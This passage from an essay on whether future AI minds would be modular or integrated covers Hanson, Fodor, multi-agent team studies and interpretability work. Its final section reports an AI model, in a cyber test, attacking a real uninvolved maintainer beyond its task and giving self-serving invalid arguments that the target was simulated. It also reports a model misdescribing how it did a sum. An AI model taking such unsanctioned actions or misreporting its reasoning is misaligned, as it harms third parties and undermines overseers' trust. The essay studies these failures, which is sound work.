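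Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world, and proposed testing a system by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he expected that Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words.

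The success of language models supports parts of both positions. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Lenat expected, but they got it by applying one general learning procedure to text, not from people entering facts one by one. Hanson later wrote that a broadly capable system would probably need thousands of good modules, and that getting much better at learning would mean getting better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Language models don't fit this description well, since a better training method often improves a model's performance in many subjects at once. However, their progress has come from years of changes to data, training methods and hardware at several companies, which fits Hanson's view better. He could therefore be right that AI improves through many separate advances but wrong that the resulting system would consist of many modules.

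### Brain code and written code

Hanson also has a more specific reason to expect future minds to be divided. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he treats brain structures as a kind of code and asks why they are less modular than software.

He attributes this to evolution's shortage of hardware. Brains use a lot of energy and take up scarce space, and evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware. It could therefore add an ability only by growing more brain, deleting something old, or finding a more compact way to represent what was already there. Over a very long time, this search for compactness produced code that was well integrated but hard to take apart. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they can write something new in a blank file and connect it to the old code in as few places as possible. They also have to predict what their code will do, which is easier when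 each piece depends on little else. The resulting software is modular but not very well organised, and it "rots", meaning that each change makes it more fragile until someone rewrites it.

Three phone apps that calculate routes can each have their own code for it, because the phone has plenty of memory. An animal that has to find food, escape predators and get home can less easily support three separate navigation systems. This scarcity of resources would help explain neural reuse.

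Hanson expects code written by other code to be even more modular, worse organised and quicker to rot, because the code that writes it is less well integrated than a brain and can produce new code with very little effort. Programmers already treat the output of a compiler, which turns their code into machine instructions, as disposable. When the original code changes, they run the compiler again instead of editing the old output. If a superintelligence were mostly software written by software, its mind could be much more divided than ours.

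Simulations of evolving networks cast doubt on one part of Hanson's account, because scarcity can evidently push a network towards modularity as well as away from it. Clune and colleagues got more modular networks when they penalised wiring, and Bullinaria's squared-error networks evolved separate modules more reliably when they had fewer units to work with. Hanson could answer that he is comparing brains with software, not small brains with larger ones. Even so, his account explains why programmers write modular code more convincingly than it explains why brains are not modular.

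Trained networks fit neither of Hanson's categories. He mentions code that comes from statistical analysis of large datasets, but only as a small part of artificial code. Nobody writes a trained network's internal code, and a new ability has to share a fixed number of weights with all the others, as it would in a brain. That may help explain why the language models Han and colleagues studied had small specialised cores and a lot of shared machinery. But a trained network is also a file that engineers can copy to other hardware, run on thousands of machines at once or replace with a larger version. A superintelligence made of several trained networks might therefore be divided into separate parts, like software, with each part integrated like a brain.

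His prediction about code written by code also changes if a trained network does the writing. He says a large, well-integrated brain concentrating on a piece of code should make it coherent. Language models now write software, and to the extent that they are well integrated, his reasoning gives no reason to expect their programs to be more fragmented than programs written by people.

### Minds that outsource their parts

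In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines how uploads, which are whole human minds running as software, could end up divided. Researchers learn to isolate the modules of these minds and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads.

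An upload then has little reason to do its own arithmetic or find its own words when it can hire modules that do these things better. It may eventually pay an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves produce work that costs more, so competition gradually drives them out. Bostrom worries that the resulting economy could be immensely productive but contain no conscious beings.

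For this to happen, a module must be useful outside the mind in which it developed. Parts that learned together may depend on signals that have no meaning in another mind, in which case a buyer would have to retrain the part or the rest of the mind. Bostrom allows that if a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit a particular executive, the most efficient unit might still be something like a whole mind. But he sees no strong reason to assume so, since the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of neurons.

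### The case for integrated agents

Hanson's 2019 response to Drexler, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes several critics of Drexler who think that whole agents would outperform collections of services. Their objections also apply to Bostrom's traded modules. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, notes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, overtook systems that people had divided into stages. Shah expects services to arrive first because they need less computing power, but expects a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once someone can build one. Another critic argues that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts, and that services needing the same faculties would work more efficiently as one system.

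Human supervision can also slow work down. Drexler wants people, with help from AI, to break a large goal such as curing cancer into narrower ones they can check. Peter McCluskey says this could delay the cure by hours or perhaps months compared with an agent that did the whole job alone. He has not found a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use such an agent, but he considers this one unsettlingly close.

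Hanson replies with an analogy from the economics of firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, but most scholars today think that even unregulated firms wouldn't grow that large. Firms tend to make the things that must fit closely with their main decisions or are hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Hanson thinks people who expect one huge, unstructured AI are repeating an old mistake about firms and software.

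The comparison with firms suggests where an AI's internal boundaries might fall. An AI could easily delegate the layout of a circuit to an outside tool, because it can state exactly what it needs and check the result. Deciding which of ten research projects to pursue is harder to delegate, because almost anything the AI knows might matter. But some of the limits on firms may not apply to an AI. A manager can supervise only so many people, and employees have interests of their own, whereas one model can use the same knowledge in thousands of conversations at once.

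The rise of general models is a stronger reply to Drexler. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his report, published two months before GPT-2, missed the importance of foundation models. These are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular jobs, an extreme case of the generalist's saving from shared learning. In the essay's invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation of it costs $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but each later task costs a thousandth as much with the general model, so automation can then spread very quickly.

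Specialized systems may still remain in use, because smaller models cost less to run. An AI that manages a company might need as much general ability as possible, while one that translates menus needs much less. But most of these specialized systems would be trimmed versions of a few general models. They might share concepts and tendencies even without communicating, and a flaw in one general model could appear in every system derived from it.

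### Teams of copies

In many of the AI teams that developers build, the members are even more closely related, because they are all copies of the same model. Each copy works as an agent, meaning that it repeatedly takes an action, such as running a search, and uses the result to choose the next one. One copy has instructions to plan, another to search and a third to criticise, and they send each other messages. The copies have the same skills and differ mostly in the information they have, since each has its own instructions and its own record of the work so far.

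In the largest comparison, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared one agent with four kinds of team. In one kind the copies never communicated. The others used a central organiser, discussion among equals, or both. The tools, the prompts and the total computing budget stayed the same. The results for five of the six sets of tasks were:

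| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

These changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, the best teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. In the sixth set, which involved typing commands to a computer, copies that never communicated did 2 percent better than one agent, while those with a central organiser did 19 percent worse. On average across all the tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent.

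The difference between finance and Minecraft comes from how well the work divides. To assess a merger, one copy could examine the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and an organiser could combine their findings. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one copy to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every copy could see, and only the third did anything necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages.

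Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This figure is shaky because they calculated it by dividing one statistical estimate by another, and the numerator, the direct effect of adding agents, could easily be zero.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason why a team might do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. Since the messages come from C,

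I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has a whole file could write a summary of it and then do exactly what a reader of the summary would do, so having the file can't be a disadvantage. But this applies to an ideal reader. A real model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a long file, and a summary might then help.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and questions that require a chain of facts. The single agent and the team had the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent correct and the best kind of team 38.8. With 10,000, the scores were 42.6 and 42.3. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. A team also did better when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the text given to one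 model with random tokens, which fits the idea that dividing the work helps when a single agent has trouble using the text.

Dividing work into roles may not require separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one model can play every role in a single conversation, and that it matches or slightly beats a team of its copies at much lower cost, partly because it can reuse earlier computation. In a small pilot, one model also matched a team of different models. Such a team is closer to what Drexler had in mind.

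Teams did worst in a study of customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. In the team, one copy of the model planned and talked to the customer, a second operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi published their study plan in advance and limited how much text the team could generate, based on how much a single agent had used. Across the 12 combinations of model and company in their main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. In the two cases where the 45 percent rule predicted that a team would help, its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. When they removed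 the limit in those cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of this failure came from how Yang and Shi built the team. The planner never received the descriptions of the database tools, which only the second copy had, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The route planner had the same problem. Yang and Shi built a version that corrected it but did not rerun the full experiment. Their result, though strong evidence about this badly connected team, is therefore weaker evidence about teams in general.

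The models in these studies are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. More capable models might coordinate better, but they might also need less help, so it is hard to say whether teams will do better or worse relative to single models. Several copies working at once can also finish a large job sooner than one copy can, an advantage that comparisons at equal budgets don't measure.

Even the single agents in these experiments are made of separate parts. In Kim's study they used search engines, file editors and other tools, and counted as single because one model made all the decisions. Hanson predicted a similar division of labour, with brains handling the big picture, where everything may depend on everything else, and ordinary software handling the details. A trained network now does the job he gave to brains. These systems also include the narrow, well-defined services that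 Drexler described, but a general agent decides when to use them.

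## Integrated and unfamiliar alternatives

Fodor would not have been surprised that a general model ended up controlling the specialised tools, because he thought that perception and language could run on sealed-off modules but that deciding what to believe could not. His reasons don't depend on neurons, so they also apply to a superintelligence.

### Why belief resists encapsulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument roughly like this:

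1. The mind's central systems have the job of settling what to believe.
2. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other, and how well the evidence supports a belief depends partly on everything else one believes.
3. An encapsulated system can't take all of that into account.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. So the central systems are not modules.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which combines two ideas. Fodor calls belief "isotropic" because a fact from any subject may matter to any other. Carruthers gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun could not have been shining long enough for evolution to have done what Darwin said it had. (Kelvin didn't know about nuclear fusion.) Nobody designing a biology module in 1850 would have given it access to facts about the sun.

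Fodor also calls belief "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because qualities such as simplicity belong to a whole set of beliefs. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and looked for an unseen planet, because giving up the law would have meant revising far more of their beliefs. They found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another unseen planet but found none, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's. Both times, they had to judge how much of physics each explanation would change.

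These examples come from science, which has taken thousands of people several centuries. One person wondering whether it will rain may not need to consider so much. The Encyclopedia replies that Fodor's argument only requires everyday thought to be fairly global, which is hard to deny. The comparison with science also suits a superintelligence better than a person, because we would expect such a system to do the work of a whole scientific community. If its chemistry module had no access to its geology module, it would miss discoveries that human chemists and geologists make by talking to each other.

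Carruthers rejects premise 4. His modules need only be cut off from some outside information, though in *On Fodor's Problem* he still expects their processing to be "significantly encapsulated". The Encyclopedia concludes that central systems might then be modular in a different sense, but that Fodor's argument still holds for modularity as he defines it. That seems right. Patients also provide little evidence for separate modules in central thought. People who have trouble reasoning about social exchanges, for example, have other social difficulties too.

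Carruthers's weaker requirement can also be too easy to meet. If a system excludes different information for every question, it has no lasting boundary and is really an integrated architecture.

Fodor had another objection to a mind made only of specialists, which he called the input problem. Something has to send each problem to the right specialist, and whatever does so must handle problems of every kind. Barrett's answer is the common pool, where each specialist picks out the inputs that fit it, as enzymes do. A mixture-of-experts model instead uses a router, which handles every kind of text, as Fodor said it must, but is tiny compared with the experts. So even if Fodor is right, a mind could be almost entirely modular.

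Some theorists think that even perception is less separate from thinking than Fodor supposed. On predictive-processing accounts, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. The philosopher Andy Clark suggests that there may then be no line between perceiving and thinking. Zoe Drayson replies that a level can influence the one directly below it without influencing every level further down, so perception could still be insulated from some of the higher levels.

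### Whether attention provides global access

Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. He doubted that the usual computational models could capture highly global processes.

AI researchers know a related difficulty as the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces it to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who asked how a program could deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off,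 this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell which consequences are irrelevant, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of them.

The attention mechanism in language models avoids this kind of paralysis. For each word it processes, the model gives every available word a score s, and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

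share of word j = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

where the sum runs over all the available words. The model doesn't have to prove that a word is irrelevant before moving on, because irrelevant words simply receive tiny shares.

Irrelevant words can still dilute the attention of a system that has access to everything. Suppose one relevant word scores 10 and all the others score 0. Among 1,000 irrelevant words, the relevant one gets 96 percent of the attention, but among 100,000 it gets only 18 percent. Real models can learn larger gaps between scores and make many such comparisons in parallel, so this is not a fixed limit.

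A model has something close to the access Fodor had in mind within the text it is reading. A remark about the sun on page 3 can affect a conclusion about fossils on page 300. But most of a model's knowledge is in its weights, and attention cannot search the weights as it searches a text. The right fact has to become active while the model processes the question, and the question's wording may not trigger it. People have this trouble too. Fodor thought that facts about plants could bear on questions about the stars, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". A model that reasons in writing can avoid part of the problem by putting facts into the text, where attention can compare them.

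The Quinean side of belief is harder, because comparing pairs of words doesn't measure how simple a theory is. Many layers of comparisons might still produce a usable substitute for such a measure. Language models now prove theorems and write software, so either computation can do more global reasoning than Fodor expected or these tasks need less of it than he thought. He may still be right that nobody understands how global reasoning works.

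Fodor's prediction that a system with free access to all its information would have no specialised regions looks less accurate. Attention gives language models fairly free access to what they read, yet Han and colleagues found that different neurons matter for different kinds of reasoning.

### One learner and many programs

Evolutionary psychologists sometimes compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with a separate blade for each job. Samuels doubts that such a mind would solve problems more easily than a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs. A desktop computer works in the second way, running its chess and tax programs on the same processor rather than on separate hardware.

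The two designs might have identical skills but would fail differently. A faulty processor stops everything, while a fault in the tax program spoils only the tax return. A stored program can therefore be a module under the working definition, even though it does nothing until the general mechanism runs it.

It can be hard to tell which design a system has. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, an old processor with about 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely. They ran three video games on a simulated 6502 and disabled transistors. Losing certain transistors stopped one game but not another. Those transistors did generic work, such as decoding instructions, that one game happened to need and another didn't, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that they were devoted to *Donkey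 Kong*. Some of the neurons that researchers find by ablation in language models may also do generic work, so a general processor could be mistaken for a set of specialists.

Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the brain is mostly a general learner. On this view, evolution supplied the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, while experience supplied nearly everything else. In an experiment published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed feature detectors typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes also rely largely on what is normally visual cortex.

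Another argument for general learning is that genes can hold only so much information. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) puts the human genome at about 1 gigabyte. Recording the brain's 100 trillion connections at two bytes each would take 200 terabytes, or 200,000 times as much, so the genome can't list every connection. But it could still contain compact rules for growing useful circuits, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues, so these figures don't rule out inborn modules.

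Cannell accepts that the cortex has modules, but describes them as general-purpose ones that experience fills with specialised code. The ferrets' auditory cortex, for example, learned to see because it received signals from the eyes. If Cannell is right, the boundaries between an AI's modules will depend heavily on its training data.

AI developers have a practical reason to avoid designing the parts themselves. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech and vision, systems based on search and learning overtook programs that researchers had spent years building around their own understanding. Salatiello, who favours modular designs, acknowledges that scaling laws support Sutton, since performance improves steadily with more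 data and larger models. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) also argues for modules but concedes that large models trained end to end perform remarkably well on many tasks.

Sutton criticised structure that people build in by hand. A general learner may still form its own divisions, so his argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would be undivided. It counts most strongly against an AI whose designers copied its parts from a psychology textbook, with one for memory, one for planning and so on.

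### The 2026 case for modular structure

Salatiello thinks that scale has greatly advanced AI but requires too much data and energy. Large language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which would take a person 5,000 to 50,000 years to read. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in 18 years. Salatiello attributes much of human efficiency to modularity. But brains differ from GPT-3 in many other ways, and the comparison leaves out what they inherit from a very long period of evolution.

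Salatiello also argues that developers should build modules for particular problems because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no design suits every problem. But the theorems don't favour modules, because a collection of modules and whatever chooses among them form a single system, and the theorems apply to that system as well.

A better argument is based on the number of examples a system needs to learn a task. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports that an undivided network tends to need more examples as a task gains dimensions, which are roughly the things that can vary independently. In controlled tests, a modular network can need only a constant number if its divisions match those of the task. Suppose an outcome depends on ten factors, each with ten possible settings. A learner that assumes nothing might have to see all 10 billion combinations. If the effects of the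 factors add up, a learner that knows this needs only 91 well-chosen examples, one as a starting point and nine more for each factor.

But if the factors interact, a learner that treats them separately will go wrong no matter how many examples it sees. Salatiello's own review of the evidence finds that modular networks generalise well when researchers know a task's structure and assign the modules accordingly, but that they often fail to specialise and show no consistent advantage when nobody knows the structure. This is a serious weakness in the case for a modular superintelligence, because the problems we would most want it to solve are often those whose structure nobody yet understands.

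Salatiello also counts the layers of an ordinary network as modules, and on that basis cites a theorem about deep networks. The theorem covers functions that combine eight inputs in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and then combine the last two. To approximate such a function to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−8/m) units, where m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network whose layers follow the same pattern needs on the order of 7ε^(−2/m). With ε = 0.1 and m = 1, and ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep one needs 700. But the large models that Salatiello criticises already have many layers, so the theorem is not a reason to divide them further.

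Seol wants modules with different structures as well as different knowledge. The brain's visual and motor areas have different arrangements of cells, whereas developers use one design, the Transformer, for text, images and sound. Even the experts in a mixture-of-experts model have the same structure and differ only in their weights. Seol blames the hardware market, because Transformers suit the graphics chips developers already use. Seol proposes connecting visual and auditory modules, a memory core, a working-memory buffer and an executive gate through standard interfaces.

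Seol's best evidence is the convolutional network, whose wiring assumes that nearby pixels are related. Such networks learned to recognise images from a fraction of the data that later designs required. This shows that the right structure reduces the data needed, but developers with enough data could still use the later designs. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture* instead criticises large models because their workings are tangled and opaque. People who have to inspect a superintelligence might therefore want it to have modules even if it could think well without them.

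Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also expected an AI to have many specialised parts. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent subsystems and blamed earlier failures in AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He compared these subsystems to the heart, whose removal stops the whole body rather than making it less efficient. If all of a mind's parts were like that, it would have many specialised parts but hardly any modules under the working definition, because no part could fail alone.

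Language models have since gained many abilities from one simple learning procedure, which counts against Yudkowsky's view of how to build an AI. He also thought that an AI might learn to converse only late in its development, but language models started with language. Their success doesn't refute his claim that intelligence is complex, though, because training can produce complexity that nobody designed.

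### Parts with no human counterpart

Human faculties usually last for decades, but an AI could make a part for one job and then delete it. Developers already add small networks called adapters to trained models. If a layer of the model turns an input x into l(x), an adapter f can change the result to

l(x) + f(x)

and removing f restores the original model exactly. Salatiello describes models that combine one adapter for a task with another for a language. In principle, 10 task adapters and 20 language adapters could cover 200 combinations.

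A superintelligence might create an adapter for a single negotiation and discard it the same day. It might also write an ordinary program and connect it to its own thinking. In Yudkowsky's example, this would be as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write a search program that fed directly into his intuition about the board. Hanson worries that code written by code will rot quickly, but this matters less if the code only has to last a day. However, the mind's modules might then change from one day to the next, so a map of them could soon be out of date.

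Other divisions could exist only in time, as when one model plans, searches and criticises in turn, following different instructions for each role. A developer can rewrite the critic's instructions without changing the planner's, but damage to the shared weights might affect both. The critic may therefore not be located in any particular group of neurons, even though the system can perform that role.

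The boundaries might also fall in places where people have none. Human programmers read code with eyes and brains that evolved for other purposes, but Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could have a sensory system for code and might notice a bug as directly as we notice a red berry among green leaves. He also expects the line between automatic and deliberate thought to blur, because software can move computing power between processes much more freely than a brain can. He thinks the sharp distinction between an individual and a group may also be a special case that applies to humans.

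Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, imagines minds for which that distinction would not hold. He starts from the philosopher John Campbell's idea of intelligent creatures that often split and merge, passing on their memories each time. Shanahan adds that they would need stable periods between these changes, or they could never finish a train of thought. They could still do science and wonder whether their experience was an illusion. But Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" would not suit them, and Shanahan proposes "there is thought" as a better starting point.

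Copying and splitting memories would be easier in software than in animals. Shanahan leaves open how to merge memories, which looks much harder. If two copies of an AI have reached opposite conclusions about the same person, joining their records doesn't settle which conclusion the merged mind should act on.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it behaves like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Modularity is one of the inward features they list, along with speed, redundancy and the shortcuts a mind uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an outwardly familiar explanation of an inwardly strange method when it added two numbers by parallel paths but said it had carried the 1.

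Unusual mistakes can reveal this internal strangeness. Researchers can make an image classifier give a photograph an absurd label by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that such errors no more show a lack of intelligence than optical illusions do in people. The errors may also offer clues to a system's internal boundaries, as the effects of brain injuries do for the human mind.

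Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an AI that is far better than us at some things and worse at others is much more likely than one that beats us at almost everything. They argue that as long as its architecture differs from ours, we will probably keep some advantages. But a different architecture guarantees only a different pattern of strengths. An AI could be much better at algebra than at comforting people and still be better than any human at both. As it improved, it would make fewer of the odd mistakes that reveal how it works, so it might seem more familiar even if its inner workings stayed just as strange.

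### Whether all these minds are equally plausible

The wide range of possible minds doesn't make a modular superintelligence, an integrated one and one we could not recognise equally likely. This holds even if, as Yudkowsky once suggested in a line Shanahan quotes, one AI might differ more from another than a person does from a petunia.

If we give every category of mind equal odds, the probability of a modular mind depends on how we choose the categories. With two categories, modular and non-modular, it is one half. If we divide the non-modular minds into integrated and unrecognisable ones, it falls to a third, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

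The probability that an AI's mind is modular depends on how likely the process that creates it is to arrive at each design. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 possible designs are modular, but developers are 500 times as likely to arrive at any given modular design as at any given non-modular one. The odds in favour of a modular mind are then 5,000 to 990, a probability of about 83 percent. These figures are invented, but real systems can show the same pattern. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were rare among those we can imagine and common among those that exist.

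We have little evidence for estimating the odds. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that human intelligence, in individuals and in civilisations, is the only general intelligence available for study. The paper therefore tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what ours happens to have. Language models offer a second case, but not an independent one, since they learned from human writing.

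Shanahan suggests that creative thought may require a huge number of parallel processes and a way to focus them all on one problem. If he is right, a design that could not bring its parts together in this way would not produce a superintelligence. A superintelligence could still have modules, provided they could work on the same problem.

Training methods also favour some designs over others. A router that switches modules completely on or off saves computation, but Salatiello notes that standard gradient-based training can't handle those abrupt choices without special techniques. Standard training works if the router blends the outputs of all the modules, but then every module has to run every time. So the easiest design to train tends to keep all the parts connected, but developers also have a reason to use only a few at once, to save computation.

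Data and hardware also matter. If language models took some of their divisions from human writing, a system that learns mostly by trial and error in simulations is more likely to have divisions people wouldn't recognise. Chips that are good at running many copies of one structure make Seol's mixture of different structures more expensive, even if the mixture would think better.

AI developers can also reach designs that evolution could not. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter combinations to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare combination a new meaning might be useful, but it would disrupt almost everything in a complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. Engineers can plan changes that only work together, so a design's absence from nature is weak evidence that AI will never use it.

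If AIs begin to design their successors, they may explore designs that human developers would find too complicated to build or too hard to inspect. But the first AIs to do this will start from systems that people trained and chips that people chose. They will also have to consider whether replacing a design that already works is worth the effort.

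## How weakly coordinated parts would behave

If a superintelligence has parts that work together badly, the kinds of mistakes they make will depend on whether they lack shared information or a shared goal.

Current language models already behave in ways that resemble these failures. An undivided system can be inconsistent too, so these cases don't by themselves show that a model has separate parts. An undivided system may respond differently to small changes of wording, or it may never have learned to describe what it does.

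### Skilled work with a wrong explanation

An AI whose parts share too little information could do skilled work but explain it wrongly, like the route planner whose explaining network received only the finished map. The explaining part would have to rely on the reasons people usually give for such decisions, so its errors would sound sensible. A more capable planning part wouldn't improve the explanations and might make them less accurate, because its methods could differ more from the ones people describe.

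People also give wrong reasons for what they do. Split-brain patients, for example, wrongly explain actions that their nonspeaking hemisphere started. But a listener can often guess a person's real reason because the listener has also been hungry, tired or jealous. An AI whose intelligence is very unlike ours might base a decision on a pattern that no listener would think to ask about.

The clearest example in a current model is still the sum 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced it by building an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The calculation seems to go like this:

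1. One path uses the rough size of the numbers. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for a sum near 92.
2. The other path uses the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and activates another for a sum that ends in 5.
3. Together, the two results pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

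Yet when asked, the model said it had carried the 1. The researchers also traced how it produced its answer in that conversation and found the same features active, so it had not switched to the method it described.

This could be an arithmetic part that the rest of the model cannot inspect. Only its method is missing from the explanation, and its results are widely available. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which gives the year 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In another problem, (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the 9 as an intermediate step and answered 27.

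An internal barrier would explain this, but so would a gap in training, since the model may have learned to explain sums only by imitating people. To test this, researchers could train the model on a few accurate descriptions of its own method. If it could then correctly describe how it does other kinds of sums, it must already have had access to the information. Until someone finds a barrier, the gap in training seems the simpler explanation. The example also doesn't show how common such gaps are, because the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

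### Conduct that depends on which part is active

Parts might also share all their information but not their goals. In a company's AI, for example, one part might have been rewarded in training for negotiating low prices, and another for keeping suppliers in business. A struggling supplier would then get harsh or generous terms depending on which part answered its email. Better communication might make this worse, since the negotiating part could push harder once it learned that the supplier was desperate. Outsiders would also learn to send each request to the part most likely to agree.

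Some people are kind at home and ruthless at work, but they have the same memories, reputation and capacity for shame in both places, which limits how far their conduct can diverge. The conduct of an AI's parts could diverge further, because one part might never bear any consequences of what another did.

Something that looks like this failure happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the incident serious but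 reports that it caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. The model worked from a summary of its earlier progress, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. When asked, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task once the summary contained about four of these additions. When allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions.

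Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. For some models, this gap between answers and actions was smaller when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Two parts with different goals, one for judging conduct and one for completing tasks, would produce this pattern. Both kinds of run started from the same summary, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. But a fact in a text can have little effect on what a model does next, and a long technical task may not draw attention to the relevant facts the way a direct question about harm does. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

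The researchers found a similar gap on a different question in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. In only 2 percent of runs did Mythos 5 consider whether it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified that purpose 45 percent of the time. It had no obvious conflict of goals here, so being asked probably prompted the idea.

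Strong enough wording in the summary could also change what the model did. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still alarming, but a real barrier between the text and the model's actions would have blocked this instruction too.

The model's bad arguments are further evidence against separate parts. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers use such tools. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often the longer it had worked on the task.

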